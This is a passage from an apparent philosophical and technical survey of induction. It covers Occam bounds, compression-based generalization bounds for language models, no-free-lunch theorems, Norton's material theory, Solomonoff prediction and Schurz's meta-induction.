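A learner, however, chooses its rule after seeing the data, and among many rules one may look good by luck. The bound therefore has to hold for all the rules at once. Fix a code in advance, and let |h| be the length of h in bits. Let d be the total probability of failure that we are willing to accept, and allot to each rule the share d × 2^(−|h|). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives

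ε = √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

By the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most d, so the chance that any rule breaks its own limit is at most d. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule h in the code therefore satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

For 100,000 examples and d = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 0.06 above its training error. For a rule of 100,000 bits the margin is about 0.59, which is useless for yes-or-no questions, since random guessing has an error of 0.5. This makes sense because a rule that long could memorize the answer to every example.

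The derivation requires only that the code be fixed before anyone sees the data, so a code that gives "grue" a short name and "green" a long one is just as valid. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior can be read as a code, with short codewords for whatever it favours. Short code length protects against overfitting, but nothing guarantees that a short rule will fit the data. Learning theory gives a reason to choose from a small collection of rules, but no way to tell which small collection contains a good one.

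Still, a learner can find out whether its code was a poor choice. If every short rule has a high training error, the learner can see that and try another code on fresh data. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam’s Razor*, calls guarantees of this type "what you see is what you get". The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source, however, so it does not extend to emeralds examined after Goodman's date *t*.

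### Bounds for neural networks

Writing out every parameter of a large neural network in full gives a bound too loose to be useful, which researchers call *vacuous*. For example, a model with 800 million 16-bit parameters takes 12.8 billion bits to write down. With ten million training documents, the margin would be about 21, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

A trained network may have a much shorter description than a list of its parameters. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues encoded only the difference between a network's random starting point and its trained state, and restricted training so that this difference would compress well. They obtained the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters. Larger models compressed better and got better bounds, which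 is evidence that they were not merely memorizing more text.

Under these restrictions, the models that got useful bounds wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues reduced this problem in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) by counting each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than each document, as a data point. This makes n far larger, so the models need less compression. The team obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

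*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures a network's description length without compressing the finished network. In its setup, a sender transmits the labels of a training set in blocks to a receiver who already has the unlabelled images. The sender encodes each block using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier blocks. The receiver can repeat the training step by step, and so ends up with the final network without being sent its parameters. The total message is longer than if both had used the final network from the start, and the difference in bits is called the regret.

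Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the description length of its parameters, in a code that depends on the training procedure, is at most the expected regret. They use this to bound the true error. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, the regret also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. Some of this agreement is expected, because each block is scored before the network has trained on it and so works much like a small test set.

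### Whether the bound supports Occam's razor

Computer scientists have often presented results like the Occam bound as a justification for preferring simple hypotheses. The best-known version is a theorem that Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor". It shows that a learner that always finds a rule that fits the examples and is much shorter than the list of them will probably be approximately correct, given a manageable number of examples.

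In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected that the proof works because the learner chooses from a limited number of rules, and that simplicity plays no part in it. He proved a parallel theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex rules in a finite collection and needs no more examples than the original learner. If the original theorem justifies Occam's Razor, his would equally justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor". Both learners also depend on an unstated assumption that the limited collection contains something close to the truth.

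The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made a similar point in a note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose numbers have the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For 100 examples there are 25 such rules, and most of their numbers are too long for anyone to write out. A rule with a true error of 10% has a chance of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, of fitting all 100 examples. The chance that any of the 25 rules is that bad and still fits is therefore below 1 in 1,500. Although "rule 97^(97^97)" is itself a short description, the bound doesn't depend on that, because the same calculation would hold for 25 enormous rules picked by lottery before anyone saw the data.

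Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann's alternative learner is not well defined. Many coding schemes can express the same rule in infinitely many ways, each longer than the last, so there may be no "most complex" rule to start from. Because lengths do have a minimum, a learner can start with the shortest rules and gradually allow longer ones, eventually reaching the true rule without knowing anything about it beforehand. A learner that starts from an arbitrary collection needs prior knowledge to be sure the collection contains the true rule.

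Shalizi thinks it unfair to call Herrmann's learners ill-defined. He thinks they are well defined but depend on how the rules are written down, as do the original Occam learners. The argument about where to start is stronger, but it supports a weaker claim than Occam's razor. A learner would also reach the truth by working through any list that eventually includes every rule, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that description length is just a convenient way to order the rules. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they do claim a practical benefit for someone who knows little about the problem.

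Sterkenburg thinks the preference for simplicity has a justification beyond convenience. Anyone who wants training error to be a reliable guide to true error has to accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. But he means the simplicity of a collection of rules, measured by how many different patterns of labels the collection can fit. The family of sine curves is maximally complex by this measure because it can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, even though it has only one adjustable number. A collection containing a single rule is maximally simple, however long that rule is.

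## No-free-lunch theorems and the case that all induction is local

The Occam bound doesn't specify which small collection of rules a learner should use. The *no-free-lunch theorems* turn this gap into an argument against any general rule of induction. In their best-known form, they show that all learners do only as well as chance, on average, when all possible targets are weighted equally. The simplest version can be proved just by counting.

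### Counting the functions that fit

In the earlier example, a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set, and the learner knows only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The learner has to predict its output at 0. Any function on these numbers is a list of 19 outputs, one for each input. The data fix three entries in the list, and each of the other 16 can take any of 19 values, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Fixing the output at 0 as well leaves 15 free entries, so each of the 19 possible answers agrees with exactly 19^15 of the fitting functions, or about 15 quintillion.

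The general theorem, as Ebtekar and colleagues state it, has the same proof. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output. The learner sees the same data whichever of these functions is true, so it has to make the same guess, which is right for exactly 1/k of them.

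More careful statistics doesn't change this. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all the functions ends with equal weights on the 19^16 survivors, and still gives each answer at 0 a probability of 1/19. Another statistician might pick a surviving function at random and test it on four inputs she has held back. About one pick in 130,000 will pass. If she keeps picking until one passes, that function will match the data on seven inputs, but its prediction at any of the other twelve will still have a 1 in 19 chance of being right.

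In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a smaller example in which the learner gets feedback after every guess. On three successive mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in the last. This is because, for any given method, each pattern of hits and misses comes from exactly one history. "The same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday" therefore have identical records across the eight histories.

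### Wolpert's theorems and the textbook version

David Wolpert made results of this kind famous. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he counted errors only on cases outside the training set, so that memorizing the training data would not lower a learner's measured error. He showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first has the lower expected error as on which the second does.

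Wolpert's most provocative example concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose among learning algorithms. A scientist trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the lowest error. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the *highest* error, yet the two methods perform equally well when averaged over all targets. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation wins. He also thinks cross-validation is close to the scientific method, because scientists judge a theory by experiments they run after formulating it. Scientists argue about almost every other inductive bias, including the preference for simplicity, but he observes that nobody debates the bias toward cross-validation, even though it has never been successfully written down as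 an assumption about the world.

The version in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's machine learning textbook concerns yes-or-no labels and a sample that covers at most half of the possible inputs. Under these conditions, for every learner, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4 and some other learner makes no errors. This version makes no claim about averages across tasks.

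To see why, suppose that all inputs are equally likely. Averaged over every possible target, a learner mislabels half of the inputs it hasn't seen. These unseen inputs make up at least half of the total, so the learner's average error is at least 1/4, and its error on some target must be at least that high. A second learner that ignores the data and always outputs that target makes no errors on it. The proof weights all targets equally, but the conclusion holds whether or not they are equally likely.

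A learner can fail even when a computer program could generate the data. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to defeat any computable method for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. In Sterkenburg's short version, one runs the method at each step and then writes down a symbol to which it assigned a probability of at most 1/2. A program can follow this procedure, so a different method can predict the resulting sequence perfectly.

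### Learning which bias works

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting theorem also applies to learning a bias from earlier problems. People have solved thousands of problems before they approach a new one, so they have some idea of which biases tend to work, and one might hope that a learner could pick up its bias in the same way.

Suppose a learner faces a series of N problems, each a function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs, and generously assume that it sees the whole function after each problem. There are 19^19 possible functions, about two septillion. If we number them, the series is itself a function from a problem's position to the number of the function at that position. Predicting the next problem means predicting this larger function at a new input, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. In general, with n inputs and k outputs, there are k^((N−m)n) ways for the series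 to continue after m problems, and each of the k^n possible functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

A learner that has seen a thousand straight lines in a row therefore has no reason, from the count alone, to expect another. The fact that such runs have usually continued in the past doesn't give it one either, because relying on that fact means generalizing about a series of series. The same theorem applies there, so Hume's circularity problem recurs at each level.

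The no-free-lunch argument also applies to inherited biases. In the toy model of evolution by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature's genes fix one function, and a creature survives the day if its function gives the right output for that day's input. Suppose the right output is always the input itself, and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. Every creature alive on the fourth morning has given the right output all three times. But if the original population contained all functions equally, only 1 in 19 of these creatures will survive the fourth day, no better than chance. Selection can strengthen a useful bias only if the first population already had it to some degree. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real populations did, because molecules form simple circuits more easily than complicated ones, and they base their reply to the theorem on a preference for short programs.

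### What the equal weighting assumes

Counting all targets equally amounts to assuming that the label of each unseen case is drawn independently, with every label equally likely, so the cases already seen carry no information about the rest. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, it is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

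Wolpert's theorem weights all possible problems equally, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. For an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, it implies with probability 1 that no program could generate the sequence. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz concluded that people who adopt it are "a priori certain that the world is irregular" (quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald). For finite data, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that almost all possible datasets are incompressible. At most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. To these critics, the theorem shows only that all learners do equally badly where there is nothing to learn. If so, it does not rule out a short training procedure that succeeds on every problem people actually have.

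In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) replies that critics mistake the uniform average over targets, which is a tool, for an assumption that all targets are equally likely. A learner's expected performance is the average of its performance on each target, weighted by that target's probability. It therefore depends on how closely the learner's strengths match the targets that are likely to occur. Knowing that some targets are more likely than others isn't enough to identify which learner matches them. Wolpert also proved a version that averages over all the probability distributions that targets might have. In this version, if one learner does better than another under some distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the others.

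Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this moves the equal weighting up a level without justifying it. They also ask what a probability distribution over learning problems could be. If it describes someone's beliefs, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance requires equal weights. If it describes physical chances, Wolpert needs some reason to think that a chance process generates learning problems, and he has not given one. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, likewise finds an implicit uniform prior in the theorem and contrasts it with his own "meta-induction", which relies on no particular prior.

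Wolpert's critics can't choose a learner merely by denying that the world is uniform, but without the equal weighting Wolpert can't say that all learners are equivalent. On some ways of scoring predictions, they aren't. The philosopher Gordon Belot proved that in several kinds of sequence prediction, for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same situations and some others, so no learner is best.

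Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore keep a weaker claim, that no method working from data alone does well in every situation where some such method does well. The textbook theorem and Putnam's recipe both support this claim, and it rules out a universal rule, at least if the rule must be computable and its success guaranteed in advance.

The theorems are also compatible with the Occam bound, though they may seem to contradict it. Wolpert concluded in 1996 that low training error, a small family of rules and a large training set do not together make low error on unseen cases probable. His result takes the data as given and averages over targets, whereas the bound describes what will probably happen, before the data arrive, for any one fixed target. If labels were random, a 1,000-bit rule would almost never fit 100,000 examples, which is why the bound would still hold. In the rare case where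 a rule did fit, it would still be no better than chance on new cases. A scientist who sees such a fit in real data has strong grounds for doubting that the labels are random, provided she gave some other possibility a reasonable weight beforehand.

### Methods that take a model as input

Learning theorists keep proving that some methods are better than others, which would be strange if no method had any justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain this by distinguishing *data-only* methods, which take in data and return a conclusion, from *model-dependent* methods, which also require the user to supply a model, such as a family of candidate rules or a prior. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to data-only methods, but many standard methods are model-dependent.

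The most common example is *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the rule in the supplied family that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the family F contains |F| rules and there are n independent examples from one source, then

expected error of the chosen rule ≤ error of the best rule in F + √(ln |F| / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the last term is less than two percentage points, whatever the source. Picking the rule with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst rule in the family. A similar guarantee covers a simple form of cross-validation, which trains m algorithms on half of the data and uses the other half to choose among them. Its expected error exceeds the best algorithm's by at most √(ln m / n), which is under three percentage points for 1,000 algorithms and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm with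 the most errors on the second half, approaches the worst algorithm's error.

Someone who supplies a model containing at least one good rule can therefore prove that minimizing errors is sensible and maximizing them isn't. This doesn't contradict Wolpert. For almost all targets in his average, every rule in a small family is wrong about half the time, so it hardly matters whether a method finds the best rule or the worst.

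The prediction therefore depends heavily on which model the user chooses. In the example with 19 inputs, empirical risk minimization predicts 0 if she supplies the straight lines and 9 if she supplies the rival family of cubics, and both times it selects the function that best fits the data within the family supplied. Sterkenburg calls this a model-relative justification and contrasts it with an absolute one, which no model can have.

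Bayes' rule works the same way, since it needs a prior. The compact, universal part of the method doesn't determine the choice between green and grue, so a defender of a simple core also needs a compact account of the model.

The guarantees also assume that the examples are independent draws from a single unchanging source, and someone has to justify that assumption along with the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and expect that attempts to justify both will quickly lead out of machine learning and back to the original problem of induction. Deep neural networks are the systems whose breadth most needs explaining, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their distinction is hard to apply there, because it is much less clear which part is the method and which is the model.

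### Why one sample of bismuth is enough

Facts about a particular problem can justify the model chosen for it, without any principle about nature as a whole. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought Hume had overlooked this. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother.

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has developed the most thorough theory along these lines. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

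- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists rely on the inference about bismuth so completely that textbooks report melting points from a few measurements. The inference about wax is very weak, yet the two have exactly the same form. Norton's explanation is a piece of chemistry. Samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. He calls the fact that licenses an inference its *material postulate*. He thinks all inductive inferences get their licence in this way, from facts that hold in a limited domain, and his slogan is "All induction is local." (Moral particularists take a similar view of ethics.)

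The general rule is hard to repair by restricting it to things that form a uniform class, because the relevant kind of uniformity varies. Samples of bismuth agree in melting point but differ in shape and location, and Norton sees no way to define "uniform" for every subject except as "whatever the rule works for". Restricting the rule to natural kinds, as the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in response to grue, leads to the same difficulty, because scientists discover what the natural kinds are by doing science. Bertrand Russell proposed a more ambitious set of postulates for induction, one of which ruled out action at a distance. If induction depended on that postulate, nobody could reason inductively in a universe where distant things affect each other directly.

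Norton (2025), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, treats simplicity as a stand-in for facts of this kind. On his view, "choose the simplest curve" is a convenient way for scientists to avoid spelling out their reasons for choosing a curve. Someone who measures the pressure of a gas at various densities starts with a straight line because she already expects the two quantities to be roughly proportional. For tides she would start with sines and cosines because she knows that tides are cyclic. A rule that favoured low-degree polynomials would put those functions last, since they have infinitely many terms when written as polynomials.

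The theory also gives an attractive account of how people become better at induction. Before Antoine Lavoisier and his successors established modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties of a substance all its samples would share. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they could generalize safely from very little evidence. They improved by learning more chemistry, without needing a better logic. If this is typical, a reasoner who does well in many subjects does so by knowing a lot about each, and need not rely on one principle that covers them all.

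Norton goes further than Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who welcome general procedures that take local assumptions as inputs. He accepts probabilities only where facts about the case warrant them, as in random sampling. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2024) also says he has proved that every calculus of inductive inference that meets some minimal conditions is incomplete.

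Norton's examples don't entirely exclude a general way of reasoning. He describes a limiting case in which the licensing fact and the evidence together logically entail the conclusion. For example, Newton proved that the near-circular orbits of the planets would slowly rotate unless the sun's attraction followed an inverse-square law, and astronomers observed that the orbits stayed fixed. All the inductive risk in such an inference lies in the background physics. The remaining step is deduction, which has the same form in every subject, so a mind with a great store of local facts could use one compact procedure to deduce their consequences. Norton's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about what justifies an inference rather than how the system that makes it is built.

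### Where the licensing facts come from

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element agree in their properties. On Norton's theory, some further fact must have justified that induction, and another fact must have justified the earlier induction that established the first. The chain seems to go on forever, stop at something nobody has justified, or be circular.

In 2003 Norton replied that this regress is much less damaging than the one facing a universal rule. Justifying a rule by its record would require an induction over inductions, then another over those, which nobody does. Tracing licensing facts, by contrast, only requires listing the reasons scientists have for their beliefs. He left open where the chain of facts ends, but suggested that it might stop harmlessly at plain facts of experience. In the epilogue to his 2021 book on the theory, he added that if the theory fails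 to halt the regress, it does no worse than every other account.

His more recent answer gives up the picture of a chain. He argues that propositions in a mature science support one another in many directions, like the two sides of an arch, and that this circularity can be benign. Scientists build such a structure by adopting a hypothesis without evidence, on the condition that they later find independent support for it. For about two thousand years, scholars derived the four elements earth, air, fire and water from the hypothesis that compounds inherit their properties from their elements, but nobody ever found that support. Modern chemists started from a different hypothesis, that elements persist unchanged through chemical reactions, and did find independent evidence for it.

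This is a believable description of how chemistry developed, but the requirement to later find independent support for provisional assumptions looks like a general rule. Norton could say that local facts determine what counts as independent, and in chemistry they surely do, but the requirement itself still appears to be the same in every science.

The account is also weakest at the start of inquiry. Scientists building an arch already know a good deal and can test a new hypothesis against it. The counting theorem applies to a learner that knows only its data. Such a learner needs a bias before it can discover any licensing facts, so those facts can't be the source of the bias.

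## Whether a preference for short programs answers the no-free-lunch theorems

Supporters of the universal prior think that favouring short programs is a starting bias that presupposes no particular subject. If they are right, the no-free-lunch theorems rule out much less than they seem to.

### Changing the weights

The theorems weight all possible targets equally. Lattimore and Hutter keep the rest of the set-up but replace the equal weights with the universal prior, which gives more weight to targets with short programs. Their learner is given the labels, 0 or 1, of all but a few inputs and has to guess the others. With equal weights, every learner is wrong half the time on average. They prove that some learner does better under the universal prior once the number of inputs is large enough.

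The proof relies on one case, where every label the learner has seen is 1. The learner then guesses 1 for the rest, and in all other cases it does no worse than chance. The target "always 1" has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are. A target with an exception among the unseen inputs needs extra code to locate the exception, so its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". They also mention that all learners still tie under some unequal weights.

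Their other result is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest target consistent with the labels it has seen. If it trains on a randomly chosen fraction θ of n inputs, its error rate on the others is at most roughly

2K ÷ (nθ)

where K is the complexity of the true target in bits, θ is small and n is large. For a 500-bit target, a million inputs and training on a tenth of them, this comes to about 1%, leaving aside some constants.

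Choosing the training data at random matters a great deal. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-digit binary numbers in order and label each with its first digit. A learner that trains on the first eight sees only 0s, so it probably concludes that every label is 0 and gets the other eight wrong. If it trains on numbers chosen by coin tosses, it will very likely find the true rule. Like Goodman's gemologist, the learner trained on the first eight has made all its observations on one side of a boundary, and its preference for simplicity leads it to the wrong rule.

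The larger question is what justifies the new weights. Lattimore and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, to the way experimental scientists choose between hypotheses, and to the fact that their bias favours no one style of structured problem over another. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the equal weighting "seems absurd" for any real situation. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the weights should depend on program length instead. And if we trust Occam's razor because simple hypotheses have worked well in science, we are generalizing from past problems to new ones, and the counting theorem applies to that step too. Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, now make this criticism of arguments from empirical success.

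### Rigging the reference machine

Program length also depends on the reference machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, on which a run of 0s that later turns into 1s has a shorter program than an endless run of 0s. Both kinds are universal, so the definition of the universal prior doesn't favor either.

It is easy to build a gruesome predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that blending any computable predictor into a universal mixture produces another universal mixture. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ρ be a predictor that is certain emeralds are green until the date *t* and blue afterwards. Now take the blend

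0.001 × ξ + 0.999 × ρ

Every emerald before *t* fits ρ perfectly, so at *t* the blend gives blue a probability of at least 99.9%. Yet on any data, the blend's total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so every regret guarantee for ξ also holds for the blend with those bits added. If the emerald at *t* is green, the weight on ρ falls to zero and the blend predicts exactly as ξ does from then on.

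The same trick works for any computable pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues, citing Leike and Hutter, conclude that a universal prior can spread its probability over sequences of a given finite length in any way. More drastic rigging takes more bits. On a machine where every program is longer than a million bits, the usual bound on errors allows a mistake at each of the first million steps.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters only if the machines are fixed before the data. Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines disappears as the sequence grows, but the difference on a fixed sequence can be anything, depending on which machines are then chosen. A doctor who must make a decision this afternoon from forty patient records is in the second situation, because her data are already fixed.

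Attempts to find a neutral machine have failed so far. In 2010 Markus Müller imagined switching at random between machines, with a switch more likely if the interpreter for the new machine is short. He asked what share of the time each machine would get in the long run, but no stable shares exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters on some agreed machine, but Leike and Hutter note that this just moves the choice to the agreed machine.

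A bad prior does more harm to a learner that also acts, because its actions affect what it observes, whereas a pure predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter give Hutter's ideal agent AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from some chosen policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. The agent then sticks to that policy as long as the reward is tolerable, and never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior.

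For prediction, supporters can reply that any two universal priors dominate each other, so neither completely rules out anything the other allows. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that their predictions converge as data accumulate, with probability 1 according to either prior. Sterkenburg notes exceptional sequences on which two such predictors never agree. The theorem means that a bad choice of machine should eventually stop mattering, at least for someone who can use the universal prior itself, but it gives the gemologist no guarantee after any particular number of emeralds.

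### Putnam's sequence

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, which formalizes the preference for short programs, because no program computes it. Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of induction, shows that no refinement will change this. Putnam thought such a logic should eventually detect every computable pattern and be something a person or machine can carry out, but he proved that no method does both.

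It is easy to construct a sequence that Laplace's rule of succession predicts poorly. After n symbols, k of them 1s, the rule gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. If each symbol in the sequence is a 1 when that probability is below 1/2 and a 0 otherwise, the rule never gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability of more than 1/2.

| Sequence so far | Laplace's probability for a 1 | Next symbol |
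|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is 01010…, a simple alternating pattern. Laplace's rule never assigns the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit on every symbol, while a very short program predicts the whole sequence without error.

The same recipe works against any predictor that a computer can run. A program that runs the predictor and applies the recipe is only slightly longer than the predictor's own program, and a rival that uses this longer program predicts every symbol perfectly. After n symbols the predictor has lost at least n bits and the rival none, so the regret grows without limit. Adding this rival to the predictor's mixture produces a new computable predictor, and the recipe then generates a sequence on which that predictor fails too. Ebtekar and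 colleagues note that adding many such rivals greatly increases the computing time without solving the problem.

Levin's construction does not give computable predictions, even though his collection includes programs that get stuck and the mixture of all of them belongs to the collection. A machine can approach the probability of any given string from below by running all the programs in parallel and raising its estimate each time another one prints the string. But a prediction is a ratio, the probability of the string followed by a 1 divided by the probability of the string. Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can go up or down, and nobody can tell which way it will go next.

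Sterkenburg has a short proof that no cleverer calculation would avoid this. Suppose some machine could approach the predictions themselves from below. We could then write 1s until its rising estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, write a 0, and repeat. The estimate must pass 1/2 each time, because an endless run of 1s would make the sequence computable, and the predictor learns every computable sequence. Since each wait ends, a program can write the whole sequence. Yet the predictor gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so it never learns this computable sequence. The machine therefore can't exist.

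A program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right prediction, but without any sign that it has settled. A forecaster with a deadline has to stop at some estimate. If she uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, her whole method is computable, and Putnam's sequence defeats it. Without such a rule, she can't carry out the method. Giving the predictors access to incomputable information doesn't help either, since Sterkenburg shows that the same arguments apply at each higher level.

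In practice, a sequence this unfavorable to the predictor would mostly come from an opponent with a copy of it, and observations of emeralds or diseases seem unlikely to follow such a sequence. Putnam's argument still shows that every usable method rules out some computable patterns in advance.

### Two excuses that don't combine

Supporters also have a standard reply to incomputability: approximate the ideal. One can, for example, stop the search for short programs after a fixed time and use the best ones found. Longer searches come closer to the ideal. Neth is willing to grant that approximating an unreachable ideal is worthwhile and that agreement in the long run excuses the choice of machine, but he argues that nobody can use both replies at once.

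Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on agreement in the limit requires that neither predictor give zero probability to anything the other allows. By Putnam's argument, a computable approximation gives zero probability to the sequence constructed to defeat it. A different approximation may well give that sequence a positive probability, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

Two predictors can be driven as far apart as possible by the same evidence. For example, one predictor treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin, so Putnam's recipe produces an endless run of 0s for it. Another starts with half its weight on the fair coin and half on endless 0s, so it gives an endless run of 0s a probability of 1/2. If 0s keep coming, the second predictor becomes nearly certain that all the remaining symbols will be 0s, while the first still gives that a probability of zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart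 proved in 2018 that whenever one prior allows something that another rules out, the first prior gives some positive probability to the two becoming polarized as shared evidence comes in.

Two approximations of the universal prior may disagree forever if one is based on a natural machine and the other on a gruesome one, or if they use the same machine but cut off the search differently. Supporters could accept only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns. But every approximation rules out some, and agreeing on which ones would mean making an assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

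Neth considers the possible reply that the universal prior represents an agent's actual beliefs and that she uses approximations only to calculate. He accepts that this would work if anyone could hold an incomputable prior, but he doubts that any physical agent can.

The dilemma is a good argument against claiming both objectivity and practicality. It shows that sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to agree on ordinary data, but not that they actually disagree. In the example, the problem comes from a predictor that nobody would choose, because it fails to detect an endless run of 0s.

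### Whether the ideal gives any guidance

Sterkenburg goes further in his survey of March 2026. He attributes the success of universal predictors to dominance rather than simplicity, partly because the same class of predictors has several definitions. One feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, which makes program length look essential. Another uses a different source of random input, and a third mixes the members of Levin's collection using any computable set of positive weights. The predictors have dominance under every definition, and so does the blend that favors "grue". Program length determines the size of each regret guarantee only after someone has chosen the machine used to measure that length.

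Solomonoff thought his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approach. Sterkenburg replies that every system already approaches it. For any computable learner, one can design a universal machine that, within some time limit, runs only that learner, so the learner counts as an approximation of the ideal. This is as true of a program that always answers "0" as it is of the best neural networks. No approximation, moreover, keeps the property that made the ideal attractive, its success on every computable pattern.

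Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether that required all this mathematics. A researcher who wants more guidance has to argue for a particular machine or approximation, which would be arguing for a particular inductive bias. Sterkenburg would rather she did so openly, by asking which kinds of data suit her learner's bias.

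### Meta-induction

The reply by Ebtekar and colleagues starts from *meta-induction*, a method of Gerhard Schurz, who also criticizes the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem. A meta-inductivist follows a weighted average of the predictions of every method available to her, giving more weight to methods that have done better so far.

In one version, she multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. Suppose two weather forecasters start with equal weights, one gives rain a probability of 80% and the other 40%, and it rains. Their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. This is the mixture behind the universal prior, but with a short list of methods in place of all programs, so she can compute it, and the same regret bound applies. With eight methods at equal starting weights, her total log loss is at most 3 bits more than the best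 method's, however that method makes its predictions.

In a second step, Schurz argues that a meta-inductivist should rely on ordinary scientific induction now because it has done better than soothsaying so far. He says this appeal to past success isn't circular, because the regret bound has already justified following successful methods without assuming that nature is uniform. Schurz's lecture slides *Meta-Induction* (2020) describe the practical stake as whether anyone has a reason to prefer science to religion.

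Wolpert denies that meta-induction solves Hume's problem. He regards it as one of many "free lunches" that exist alongside his no-free-lunch theorems and involve correlations between the errors of different algorithms. He also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that treats all *frequencies* as equally likely, so that a hundred coin tosses are as likely to give a hundred heads as exactly fifty. Wolpert objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior. The molecules of a gas, for instance, are far more likely to divide evenly between the two halves of a box than to gather in one. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that he never favoured that prior and that meta-induction doesn't depend on any prior.

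Schurz seems right that the regret bound doesn't depend on a prior, since it holds for each sequence separately. But Wolpert's other point limits what the bound achieves. If all sequences were equally likely, no method on the meta-inductivist's list would beat guessing, and neither would she. The bound guarantees only that she won't do much worse than the best method she can consult, and even that method may be bad.

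### Program length relative to what is already known

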